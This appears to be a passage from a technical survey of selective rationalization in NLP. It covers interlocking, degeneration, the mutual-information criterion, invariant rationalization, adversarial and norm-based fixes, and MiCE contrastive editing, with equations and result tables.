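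Training can also fail without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), by the same four researchers as the 2019 paper, describes a trap in which the predictor adapts to a poor selection and thereby makes better selections look worse. Its example is a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. For a model of aroma, these could be a sentence about the smell and an opening sentence about the colour. The paper's payoffs, written here as losses that both networks share, are:

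| | Predictor fitted to smell sentence | Predictor fitted to opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects smell sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects opening sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But suppose that early in training the generator mostly selects the opening sentence and the predictor learns to classify from it, for a loss of 2. If only the generator switches to the smell sentence, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has rarely received such sentences. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither network can reduce the loss by changing alone, so both stay as they are.

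The same numbers show why small steps don't help. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the generator selects the smell sentence, and let the predictor always take the better of its two options. The loss is then

$$\min\left\{\,\pi + 20(1-\pi),\ \ 10\pi + 2(1-\pi)\,\right\}.$$

The loss is 2 at $\pi = 0$ and 1 at $\pi = 1$, but it rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$. Raising $\pi$ from 0 to 0.1 increases the loss from 2 to 2.8, so gradient training moves $\pi$ back to 0. The paper proves the general version. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The minimum over many linear functions is concave, so its lowest points are at the extremes.

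Interlocking depends on the predictor performing poorly on sentences it seldom receives. If one predictor could fit both sentences at once, the loss would fall in a straight line from 2 to 1. The curve would still count as concave, but there would be no trap.

Interlocking differs from degeneration in that the good selection has the lowest loss, but training fails to reach it. With degeneration, a perfect comma code can be the best solution to the 2016 objective, so a better optimiser may only find it sooner.

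The paper's own repair, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, weighted by soft attention. The generator also uses these attention weights as its selection probabilities. The generator trains on the attention predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors, and the rationale predictor trains on its own loss plus the same penalty. Since the attention predictor always receives a little of every sentence, it can detect when a neglected one is useful. After training, the attention predictor is discarded, and the rationale predictor still receives only the selected words.

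To provoke interlocking on purpose, the researchers first trained the predictor on nothing but each review's opening sentence, which is usually about appearance. They then trained the whole system to predict aroma or palate. The figures are F1 scores against human annotations:

| Epochs on opening sentence | Aroma, 2016 model | Aroma, A2R | Palate, 2016 model | Palate, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
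| 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 2016 model's accuracy on palate never fell below 75% in these runs, even when it selected the wrong sentence every time. A2R escaped this failure more often, but not always. In the last row, the researchers removed the link between the predictors, which left a pure attention model that in theory should not interlock. It failed too, with an F1 of 2.2. They suspect that the over-trained predictor no longer passed back a usable gradient.

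On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate, but barely changed it on appearance (72.8 to 72.9). This pattern fits the diagnosis, because the 2016 model often selected remarks about the overall impression instead of aroma or palate during its first epochs, but did not do this for appearance.

### Repairs that draw on the full text

A2R keeps two separate networks for selecting and predicting. Folded Rationalization, the method in *FR*, lets them share one encoder, the part that turns words into vectors, and gives each a small output layer. The motivation was an experiment in which the 2016 model usually found better rationales when its predictor learned more slowly than its generator, and did best at about one fifth of the generator's rate. A predictor that learns slowly has less chance to fit itself to early mistakes. With a shared encoder,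 the two learn at the same pace, so the ratio doesn't need tuning.

The paper also offers a proof that sharing the encoder prevents codes, but one step is invalid. The argument is roughly that a well-trained generator should ignore uninformative words, so its encoder should give a comma and a full stop the same representation, and a predictor with the same encoder can't tell them apart. The invalid step is to infer equal vectors from equal selection decisions. A linear layer reduces a long vector to a single score, and many different vectors give the same score. Sharing the encoder may well discourage codes, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

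*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* describes a broader problem called *rationale shift*, in which the selected words drift away from the meaning of the full text, but the predictor drifts with them and still outputs the right label. Degeneration is the special case where the selection is pure noise. One symptom of rationale shift is a predictor that does well on rationales but badly on full reviews. Across five versions of the 2016 model trained on hotel service, the generators' selections matched human annotations more closely when their predictors did better on full text.

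The paper's method, DAR, trains a predictor on full reviews, freezes it, and requires the rationale to yield the right label from this predictor as well as from the jointly trained one. The frozen predictor never adapts to the generator's selections, so the two can't develop a shared code. It is close to the separate evaluator described above, but is used during training. The main reservation, which the paper raises about post hoc methods, is that a predictor trained on whole texts tends to do badly on fragments because they look unlike anything in its training data.

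G-RAT (Hu and Yu, 2024) trains a guide, an attention model with access to the full text, alongside the generator and predictor. The guide steers the predictor and gives each word an importance score that steers the generator. Unlike DAR's frozen predictor, the guide can help with selection directly, but it adds another component that may be poorly trained early on.

### Training the predictor on nearby selections

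Liu and colleagues look for the fault in the loss itself. The cross-entropy that guides the generator splits into two parts:

$$H_c(Y, \hat{Y} \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{KL}\left(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat{Y} \mid Z)\right).$$

Here $Z$ is the selection, $Y$ the label and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. The entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ measures how much uncertainty the selected words leave about the label, whatever model processes them. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how badly the current predictor handles those words. Suppose a good phrase has an entropy of 0.2 and a poor one 0.5. If the predictor has been trained on the poor phrase but not the good one, the divergence might be 0.05 for the poor phrase and 0.7 for the good one. The totals are then 0.55 and 0.90, so the generator keeps the poor phrase. This is the interlocking problem again, but separating the two terms allows a repair to target the divergence.

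Their measurements support the account. After about 100 epochs on beer appearance, the generator's selection changed by at most about two words from one step to the next, so the predictor kept training on almost the same fragments. Training accuracy kept rising, but validation accuracy and rationale quality did not. On the hotel data, the trained predictor was sometimes much less accurate on the words human annotators had marked than on the generator's selection.

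VER is a small repair that needs no extra network. During training, the program drops each selected word with a probability of 0.3 and adds the same number of unselected words at random, so about six words change in a 20-word rationale. The predictor thus learns to handle selections near the current one, without the heavy noise that ruined training on fully random selections.

With about 15% of the text selected, F1 was higher than the 2016 model's on all six beer and hotel datasets. The gain was largest on palate (51.2 to 59.9) and smallest on hotel service (46.8 to 48.0). The lead of up to 6.6 points cited in the abstract is the lead on palate over one particular competing method. Over the best competing method on each dataset, the lead is 0.9 to 4.9 points. On reading comprehension and fact-checking, the lead is under one point and smaller than the spread between runs.

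### Genetic search in place of joint training

The methods so far update the generator and predictor together. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, separate the two but, unlike staged pipelines, don't fix the selections in advance. Their system, GenSPP, starts with a population of random generators. It freezes each generator, trains a new predictor from scratch on its selections, and computes a score. Higher-scoring generators are more likely to be combined by swapping parts of their parameters, and GenSPP adds small random changes before the next round. Because each predictor is new, a good selection doesn't score poorly just because the predictor had adapted to an earlier generator.

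Genetic search needs no gradient, so there is more freedom in how to score generators. GenSPP multiplies one minus the prediction loss by one minus the mask penalty and takes the square root. A generator with perfect predictions and the worst possible mask scores 0, and one with 0.5 on both counts scores 0.5, whereas a plain sum would rate them equal. GenSPP also sets a threshold for the prediction loss, but the printed formula gives the highest score to generators that fail to meet it, which must be a mistake.

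The main test was HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which annotators marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. GenSPP reached an overlap F1 of 42.6, ahead of G-RAT at 36.2 and FR at 31.2. GenSPP classified posts less well than G-RAT, with a macro F1 of 69.7 against 73.9.

It also selected very little, averaging 0.75 words per post and nothing from posts it treated as normal. Ruggeri and Signorelli count this as a strength, since methods with a fixed selection rate have to highlight something in every post. That is partly reasonable, because a harmless post may contain no evidence. But if an empty selection always means "normal", the predictor only has to detect whether it received any words, and the generator has done the classifying. A method that fixes interlocking may therefore still allow degeneration.

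They then repeated the test after first training a generator to signal the label by whether it selected the first word of a post. The figures are F1 scores for overlap on HateXplain:

| Method | Ordinary start | Start from the bad generator |
|---|---|---|
| FR | 31.2 | 7.2 |
| G-RAT | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| GenSPP, one bad generator among random ones | 42.6 | 42.8 |
| GenSPP, all variants of the bad generator | – | 35.5 |

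FR collapses even though its shared encoder was meant to prevent this kind of failure. The last row is a fairer comparison for GenSPP than the third, where it appears immune. In the third row, GenSPP could fall back on a population of working generators, which the other methods lacked. In the last row, it leads G-RAT by only 1.2 points.

The search is also slow. A run on HateXplain took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for the other methods, using posts of at most 30 tokens and small recurrent networks. Ruggeri and Signorelli expect parallel computing to speed it up, but they have not shown that the method works on long reviews or with a large pretrained model.

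### Pretrained models degenerate more

Most of these repairs were developed on small recurrent networks. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares published and new results that suggest BERT gives worse rationales, even though it is a much larger network pretrained on general text. On beer aroma, switching from a recurrent network to BERT lowers the 2016 model's F1 from 41.8 to 32.0, FR's from 50.2 to 39.5, and G-RAT's from 52.9 to 38.4.

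They also counted outright failures, meaning reviews where the label was right, the selection contained at most 20% of the annotated words, and at least 30% of it was punctuation or function words. With BERT, the 2016 model failed this way on 47.7% of the test reviews.

Their explanation is that BERT's twelve layers repeatedly mix information between words, so the words' vectors are very similar by the last layer. A generator that works from those vectors has trouble distinguishing an informative word such as "caramel" from a comma, and a powerful predictor can predict the label from either. This is consistent with measurements in BERT and two related models, where the spread of the vectors within a sentence falls sharply at the last layer.

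PLMR, the method of Yuan and colleagues, uses the first seven layers of BERT as the generator and the remaining five as the predictor. The generator discards irrelevant words in two steps, some in layer six and the rest in layer seven, so that they stop mixing with relevant words before the final choice. When Yuan and colleagues moved the split, rationale quality was highest with seven generator layers and fell with more or fewer.

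PLMR also computes a prediction from the full text during training. With $L^r$ for the loss on the rationale and $L^x$ for the loss on the full text, the objective contains

$$L^r + L^x + \lambda\, h(L^r - L^x),$$

where $h$ is any increasing function. The paper suggests $h(x) = x$ or an exponential, and sets $\lambda$ to 1. With $h(x) = x$ the full-text terms cancel and only $2L^r$ is left, so any benefit has to come from the exponential version. Removing the full-text terms altogether cost between 1.8 and 4.5 points of F1, much less than PLMR's lead over other BERT models, so the pruning and the cut do most of the work.

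With 10% of the text selected, PLMR scored 56.8 on appearance, 64.0 on aroma and 50.2 on palate. The paper's headline gain of 31 points is over the 2016 model with BERT, which scored 25.2 on appearance. The gains of 12 to 18 points over the best earlier BERT method, which scored 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1, are more informative. On longer reviews with 20% selected, PLMR scored 89.0 on appearance, compared with 82.6 for G-RAT, a recurrent model.

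The rationales may not be faithful under this design, and these scores don't test for that. Yuan and colleagues describe the predictor's input as the selected words alone. But the predictor consists of BERT's later layers, and by the time the generator has selected the words, each word's vector already contains context from the rest of the review. If the predictor receives those vectors, unselected words can still influence its output. The model then can't guarantee that its prediction depends only on the selected words, which is what distinguishes a rationale from a highlight.

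### Who has checked the 2025 results

The gains reported for VER, GenSPP and PLMR all come from the researchers who built them, and none of the three papers tests either of the other two methods. Some comparisons with older methods are not independent either, because VER shares researchers with FR and DAR, and both creators of G-RAT worked on PLMR. The closest to an outside check is Ruggeri and Signorelli's rerun of FR and G-RAT. It confirms that G-RAT is strong on HateXplain, but on their artificial dataset of random letter strings, G-RAT scored 50.2, below FR's 54.1, and varied widely between runs.

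Scores for the same older model also differ widely between papers. On beer appearance, Liu and colleagues' version of the 2016 model has an F1 of 66.5 with 15% of the text selected, while Yuan and colleagues report 42.0 at 20%, a figure copied from earlier work. Yuan and colleagues kept the original data, with its correlated ratings, which may account for part of the gap. A large improvement over the 2016 model can therefore be due to a weak baseline as much as to a good repair.

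The datasets are also in question. Ruggeri and Signorelli excluded the beer and hotel reviews because they found overlap between the training and test sets and only 200 to 800 test reviews, each annotated by one person. VER and PLMR both base their main claims on those reviews.

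## Whether the objective picks the words that matter

Most of the repairs in the last section help training find a selection that scores well. But even the selection with the best score could consist of the wrong words, because the score measures how well the words predict the label, and words can predict a label without being the reason for it.

### Mutual information and the MMI criterion

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a label $Y$ and a selection $Z$,

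$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the selection, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both measured in bits. If half the reviews are positive, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Suppose the word "fragrant" occurs in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Someone who knows whether the word is present can be 90% sure of the label, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The word therefore provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the label.

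Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion as

$$\max_{m \in S} I(Y; Z) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad Z = m \odot X,$$

where $X$ is the text, $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies them word by word, and $S$ is the set of masks that are short and unbroken enough. The data fixes $H(Y)$, so maximising the information means minimising $H(Y \mid Z)$, which is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach on the selected words. Training a generator to lower a good predictor's loss therefore amounts to applying the MMI criterion. Nothing in the formula refers to what the words mean or why the reviewer chose the rating.

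### Taste remarks that predict the smell rating

In the beer data of Lei and colleagues, the average correlation between the ratings of two aspects is 63.5%. The highest, between taste and overall impression, is 79.1%. A remark about taste therefore helps predict the smell rating.

This is why Lei and colleagues trained on less correlated subsets. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression to predict its rating from the other four, then picked the reviews with the largest errors. A review that gave a beer five stars for everything except a two-star smell would be among the first picked for the smell model. They stopped when adding more reviews made the correlation rise sharply. They left taste out of the rationale tests because its correlation with the overall rating was still over 50%.

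This works only because BeerAdvocate reviewers rate each aspect separately. Misleading cues such as brand names or punctuation habits have no ratings to include in the regression.

Chang and colleagues use a small example to show that the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion cannot distinguish the reason for a rating from its correlates. They reduce a review to three yes-or-no remarks, on smell, palate and overall impression, each of which agrees with the smell rating 90% of the time. The smell remark influences the rating, and the rating influences the overall remark. The palate remark has no direct link to the rating. It matches the other two remarks when they agree and is random when they differ. Each remark gives 0.531 bits of information about the rating, so a generator that can select only one scores no higher under MMI by choosing smell.

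### Keeping only links that hold everywhere

Their solution is to divide the data into *environments*, groups of reviews in which the mix of remarks differs. Suppose that in a second group, favourable smell remarks make up 60% of the total instead of 50%, and the example is otherwise unchanged. The chance that each remark gives the right rating is then:

| Remark | First group, favourable / unfavourable | Second group, favourable / unfavourable |
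|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.900 / 0.900 |
| Overall | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.926 / 0.867 |
| Palate | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.912 / 0.883 |

Only the smell remark keeps the same link to the rating. Invariant rationalization (InvRat) therefore adds a condition to the MMI criterion. Once the selected words $Z$ are known, the environment $E$ must provide no further information about the label $Y$, so $H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z)$.

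To enforce this, Chang and colleagues train two predictors on the selected words. One receives only the words, and the other also receives the environment. With $L_i$ for the loss of the first and $L_e$ for the loss of the second, the generator minimises

$$L_i + \lambda\,\max(0,\ L_i - L_e).$$

Suppose a comma goes with the positive label 90% of the time in one group and 70% in another of the same size. For a predictor that isn't given the environment (here, the group), the comma indicates the right label 80% of the time, and the loss is 0.722 bits. A predictor that is given the environment can use each group's own rate, which lowers the loss to 0.675 bits. The objective penalizes the generator for the gap of 0.047. A phrase that is right 80% of the time in both groups has the same $L_i$ but no gap, so the objective favors it over the comma.

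The gap can be very small. It is about 0.002 bits for the overall remark in the beer example, so noise in training might hide the shift from 50% to 60% that in theory exposes the remark.

Chang and colleagues first tested InvRat on IMDB film reviews. They added a comma or full stop to each review, and the choice of mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training group and 70% in the other. (The printed formula gives both labels the same probabilities, which must be a misprint.) In the test reviews, the mark matched the label only 10% or 30% of the time, so a model that relied on it would usually predict the wrong label. The 2016 model selected the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy, while InvRat never selected it and reached 87.1%. Chang and colleagues left out the three-player model because it penalises the generator for leaving predictive words unselected,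 which would push it to select all the added marks.

For the beer test, they went back to the correlated reviews that Lei and colleagues had avoided. They sorted the reviews by how well the other aspects' ratings predicted the target rating. The most predictable quarter became one environment and the next quarter became the other, with 5,000 training reviews from each. Every method had to select one unbroken stretch of text. For stretches of 20 words, the overlap with human annotations (F1) and the validation accuracy were:

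| Aspect | 2016 model, F1 / accuracy | Three-player model, F1 / accuracy | InvRat, F1 / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 / 77.7 | 14.5 / 82.6 | 53.5 / 81.3 |
| Aroma | 34.3 / 78.9 | 35.8 / 83.0 | 42.6 / 81.9 |
| Palate | 21.6 / 77.1 | 22.6 / 79.8 | 48.0 / 80.5 |

On appearance, the three-player model was slightly more accurate than InvRat even though it mostly selected text about other aspects. InvRat had the highest F1 at every length tested except on aroma with ten words, where it was 0.2 points behind. Chang and colleagues helped all the methods by choosing the final models on validation reviews from the less correlated half of the data, which someone with only correlated reviews could not do.

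The method also depends on the choice of environments. Chang and colleagues suggest beer brands, since some brands look better than they taste. But "sour" is praise for a sour ale and a complaint about a lager, so its link to the rating changes with the brand. The invariance condition would therefore penalize a word that does explain the rating. A misleading cue that predicts the rating equally well in every environment, however, satisfies the condition. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three networks to toxic-language detection and again needs environments in which the misleading cues vary.

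*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) proposes a criterion that treats misleading features like noise. Removing either from a text should not change the label's probabilities given the remaining words, but removing the real cause should. The paper reports up to 10.4% better overlap with human annotations than several MMI variants. In the three-remark example, the criterion would rule out the palate remark but not the overall one. The chance of a positive rating is 90% with a favourable smell remark alone and 98.8% with a favourable overall remark added, so removing the overall remark changes the probabilities even though it did not cause the rating.

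### Why the second phrase counts for less

Correlation is not the only problem. The criterion also gives little credit for completing a rationale. Suppose "fragrant" and "delicious aroma" each agree with the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent once the label is known. Both point the same way in 82% of reviews, and the label is then 98.8% certain. In the other 18% they cancel out. The remaining uncertainty is

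$$0.82 \times 0.095 + 0.18 \times 1 = 0.258 \text{ bits},$$

so the two phrases together give 0.742 bits. The first gives 0.531 and the second adds only 0.211. A third phrase of the same quality would add 0.120. The best possible accuracy doesn't change at all with the second phrase. It stays at 90%, because a tie between the two phrases leaves the label to chance.

If the length penalty is 0.25 bits per phrase, the best-scoring selection contains only one of the two phrases, although both are equally good reasons. Fixing the selection's length does not fully solve this. A second phrase that always appears with the first adds no information, while an unrelated cue that is right only 75% of the time adds 0.070 bits, so the best-scoring selection would fill the remaining space with the unrelated cue.

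*Breaking Free from MMI* calls this diminishing marginal returns and writes the condition as $I(Y; R_2 \mid R_1) \le I(Y; R_2)$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two parts of the rationale. The condition always holds when the parts are independent given the label, but the paper acknowledges that it can fail otherwise. If "not" reverses "good" and "bad", and all four combinations are equally common, neither the presence of "not" nor the choice of adjective gives any information about the label on its own, but together they determine it.

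To measure the effect, the paper takes the words that annotators marked in beer and hotel reviews and replaces some of them with random words from elsewhere in the same review. It then feeds only these marked and random words to the trained predictor of a 2016-style model. For aroma, the loss falls and accuracy rises as the share of marked words grows, but both improve more slowly above about 60%. The remaining marked words therefore give the generator only a weak gradient.

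### Scoring words by how strongly the network responds

The paper's replacement for the MMI criterion, N2R, looks inside the predictor instead of at its output. The predictor's encoder turns the selected words into a vector, and N2R trains the generator to make this vector long:

$$\text{generator: } \min\ -\log \lVert \text{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2, \qquad \text{predictor: } \min\ H_c(Y, \hat{Y} \mid Z).$$

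The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the length of a vector, so (3, 4) has a norm of 5. $H_c$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the penalties for length and breaks remain. Training alternates between the two networks. The generator's main objective no longer contains the label, so the label affects the generator only through what the predictor has learned.

The reasoning comes from research on recognising unfamiliar inputs. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, which usually produces a large output for only some input directions. The paper's toy matrix has four rows, (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 1), with a norm of 1.73, and the input (0, 0, 0, 1) gives zero. Inputs with features the network has learned should produce a large norm, like the first, and noise should produce a small one, like the second. If useful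 information is also spread evenly over the dimensions, the norm grows in proportion to the share of useful words. The paper notes that this last assumption may not hold in practice.

The paper's measurements support the direction of its argument, but the effect is smaller than the argument implies. On aroma, the norm rises faster as the share of marked words grows, but only from about 3.6 with no marked words to about 4.1 with all of them. Even random words from the review produce a vector with a length well above zero. The training signal is therefore small early on, when the generator has found few useful words. MMI has a stronger gradient at that stage, so the paper also tests the two objectives together.

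With about 15% of the text selected, the average F1 scores over five runs are:

| Dataset | 2016 model (MMI) | N2R | MMI + N2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

N2R's gain is clear on appearance and cleanliness. On aroma, N2R is only 1.1 points ahead of the best earlier method, whose runs have a standard deviation of 2.5. For hotel service, the text reports a relative gain of 5.1% over the best earlier method, but that figure uses the combined method's score of 49.5. N2R's own score of 48.6 gives a gain of 3.2%.

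These scores measure whether N2R's selections match the annotators', while the paper's stated aim is to find what the network uses. A direct test would plant a misleading cue, as in the IMDB experiment, and check whether the norm rises when the selection includes it. The norm should rise if the predictor has learned to rely on the cue, so N2R addresses diminishing returns, but there is no clear reason to expect it to solve the correlation problem.

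### Correlations that the generator creates

Lei and colleagues' filtering and InvRat both deal with misleading links in the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that selection can create such links even in clean data. Suppose every review contains a full stop, so its presence reveals nothing about the label. If the generator selects the full stop from 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, a selected full stop indicates a positive review 80% of the time. The selected full stop gives the predictor 0.278 bits of information about the label, although it gave none in the original text. In symbols, $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$ does not imply $P(Y \mid T, g) = P(Y)$, where $T$ is the uninformative pattern and $g$ is the generator.

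Liu and colleagues trace degeneration to such links. They show a beer review in which the 2016 model selects only a full stop, an example they describe as cherry-picked. Their broader claim is that a predictor will learn from uninformative selections even when the generator has no incentive to signal the label. To test this, they trained a generator only to meet the length and continuity limits, with about 10% of each aroma review selected, and then trained a predictor on the selected fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a classifier given the full text. The full-text classifier was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the fragments contain little sentiment.

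Both figures have other explanations. The predictor did poorly on validation reviews, so it may have memorised fragments instead of learning a link created by the generator. The full-text classifier, like DAR's frozen predictor, may handle even informative fragments badly. Random selections also predicted appearance better than chance in the test by Yu and colleagues.

Their remedy, A2I, adds an *attacker*, a third network that selects words from the same review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review. If the predictor relies on "wonderful aroma", the attacker will have trouble finding that phrase in a negative review. For two classes, the objectives are

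$$\text{attacker: } \min\ H_c(1 - Y,\ f_p(Z_A)),$$
$$\text{generator and predictor: } \min\ H_c(Y,\ f_p(Z)) \;+\; \min_{\text{predictor}} H_c([0.5,\ 0.5],\ f_p(Z_A)),$$

where $Z_A$ is the attacker's selection and $f_p$ is the predictor. The last term trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker finds. The attacker resembles the counterfactual generator in the class-wise game, but it works against a predictor that outputs a label.

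Many reviews contain real praise and real criticism, so the attacker will sometimes select honest evidence for the other side. Liu and colleagues prove that this does limited harm. If a positive phrase occurs in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and $P_2$ of negative ones, and the generator and attacker select it wherever they can, the predictor settles at a probability of

$$\frac{P_1 + 0.5\,P_2}{P_1 + P_2}$$

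for "positive". With shares of 40% and 10%, that is 0.9. As long as $P_1$ is at least as large as $P_2$, it never falls below 0.75.

By the same formula, a full stop that occurs in every review has equal shares, so a code built on it still reaches 0.75, whereas it could reach 1 without the attacker. A2I therefore makes a code less effective than strong evidence, but the code remains useful.

In practice the predictor did better than this worst case. The attacker flipped the 2016 model's output much more often than chance, but with the extra training it succeeded only about half the time, which is roughly chance. Some of its successes against the 2016 model may have come from selecting real criticism in positive reviews, so the success rate does not measure uninformative patterns alone.

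On beer reviews, A2I raised the 2016 model's F1 in all nine combinations of aspect and length, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points. Each text result comes from a single random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI*, which has the same first author, reran A2I with five seeds at about 15% selection and found gains of 0.3 to 1.8 points over the 2016 model. The two papers differ most on hotel service. In the A2I paper, F1 rises from 33.5 to 47.1, with the baseline copied from *FR*. In the five-seed comparison, it rises from 46.8 to 47.1. A weak baseline probably accounts for most of the 13.6-point gain in the A2I paper.

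### When the wrong words are the honest ones

Both critiques of correlation rest on the assumption that a good rationale shows why the label is right. But a reader may want to know why the model produced it. If a model predicts smell ratings from taste remarks, a faithful rationale should highlight the taste remarks. Chang and colleagues concede that MMI selections may faithfully reflect the model's behaviour even when they do not explain the true outcome. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly treat rationales as explanations of the link between texts and labels in a dataset, and ask whether a rationale that is faithful to the model is also faithful to the data.

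The overlap scores in this section cannot separate whether a model uses the right words from whether its highlights show the words it uses. A model that predicts smell from remarks about taste, and highlights those remarks, scores near zero for smell. So does a model whose highlights are unrelated to its output. Only the first model's highlights show developers a fault they could fix.

InvRat avoids the conflict when it trains the whole system, because it changes the model along with the rationale. On the film reviews, its predictor never received the added punctuation, so leaving the punctuation out of the highlights was accurate. But suppose someone used the same objective to explain an existing classifier, by training the generator on that classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. If the classifier relied on commas to different degrees in different environments, the invariance condition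 would push the commas out of the rationale, and the reader would see sensible words and miss the fault.

A code created by the generator is a different case. A highlighted full stop is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor used it. But another classifier trained on the full texts would have no reason to use full stops, so removing the code loses no warning about a fault in the data. To distinguish such a code from a cue in the data, one can train a separate classifier on the full texts, then change the punctuation and check whether its output changes.

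## Explaining a prediction by editing the text

Changing a text and checking whether a classifier's output changes can test a suspicion about punctuation, and it can also explain a prediction. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a program that searches for such changes automatically. The program leaves the trained classifier unchanged and rewrites part of a text until the classifier outputs a different label, chosen in advance. The reader can then compare the two versions and see exactly which words differ.

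### Why this label and not that one

The argument for edits starts from research in psychology and philosophy on how people explain events. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and a good answer depends on the alternative. Ross and colleagues call it the *contrast case*, and they call an explanation that addresses it a *contrastive explanation*.

The main example is a reading-comprehension question about how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home. The options are by bus, by car, on foot and by train. In the passage, Linda writes that she and her husband will meet Ann "at the train station", and that their town is small. The model answers "by train". To explain why it did not answer "on foot", the method edits the passage so that Linda will meet Ann "at your home on foot" and the house is small instead of the town. The model then answers "on foot".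 Explaining why it did not answer "by car" would need a different edit.

Which word explains an answer depends on the alternative it is contrasted with. In a shorter example, the question is where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is the drawer. Deleting "not" explains why the answer is not "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" explains why it is not "in the laundry hamper".

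Ross and colleagues argue that highlights cannot show how a text would have to change for the model to make a different prediction. They list the models of Lei et al., Bastings et al. and Chang et al. among the methods that mark the parts of a text supporting a prediction. For example, a highlight on "train station" gives a reason for the answer "by train", but it does not show what the passage would have to contain for the model to answer "on foot".

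In symbols, let $f$ be the fixed predictor, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ the text, $y_p = f(x)$ the original prediction and $y_c \ne y_p$ the contrast label. A contrastive edit is a mapping

$$e: (x_1, \dots, x_N) \to (x'_1, \dots, x'_M) \qquad \text{such that} \qquad f(e(x)) = y_c.$$

The new text may differ in length from the original ($M$ need not equal $N$). This differs from masking, which can only keep or remove words. Ross and colleagues also want the edit to be small and the result to read like natural text. Otherwise the label might change simply because the input had become gibberish.

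### How MiCE finds an edit

The method, MiCE, uses a second network alongside the predictor. This *editor* is a language model that fills gaps in text. Ross and colleagues used the base version of T5, which was pretrained on this task. An ordinary gap-filling model does not reliably choose words that suit a particular label, so MiCE first trains the editor to do so.

For each training text, the program computes the gradient of the predictor's score for the label with respect to each word's vector, and adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components to get the word's importance. If the components for "awful" are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, its importance is 0.9. The program then blanks out the most important words, between 20% and 55% of the text, puts the label in front, and trains the editor to restore the missing words. The editor learns that the blanks in a text labelled "negative" tend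 to hold words like "awful". The label can be the true one or the predictor's own output, so the editor can be trained without labelled data.

To explain a prediction, the program again blanks out the words with the largest gradients, but now writes the *contrast* label in front of the text. In the experiments, this was the label the predictor rated second most probable. The editor generates 15 ways to fill the blanks, and the predictor classifies each resulting text.

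Blanking out too little of the text may leave the label unchanged, while blanking out too much rewrites the text needlessly. MiCE looks for the right share by binary search between 0% and 55%, starting at 27.5%. If one of the fillings produces the contrast label, it tries 13.75% next, and if none does, it tries 41.25%. With four steps, the smallest share it can reach is 3.4%, or about eight tokens in a 230-token review. The final edit can be even smaller, because the editor may put some of the original words back.

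If no filling works, the program keeps the three texts that came closest, measured by the predictor's probability for the contrast label, and continues from them. This *beam search* runs for at most three rounds. The first round tests 60 candidate texts and each later round tests 180, so a review can require as many as 420 calls each to the editor and the predictor. An average IMDB review took about 15 seconds. At that speed, editing the 5,000 reviews in the test took around 21 hours.

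### Flip rate, size and fluency

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), on newsgroup posts sorted into six topics, and on RACE, the reading test from which the train-station passage comes. The predictors were built on RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model similar to BERT. The figures are for editors trained on the predictor's own labels:

| Dataset | Predictor's accuracy | Flip rate | Size of edit | Fluency ratio |
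|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| RACE | 84.0% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

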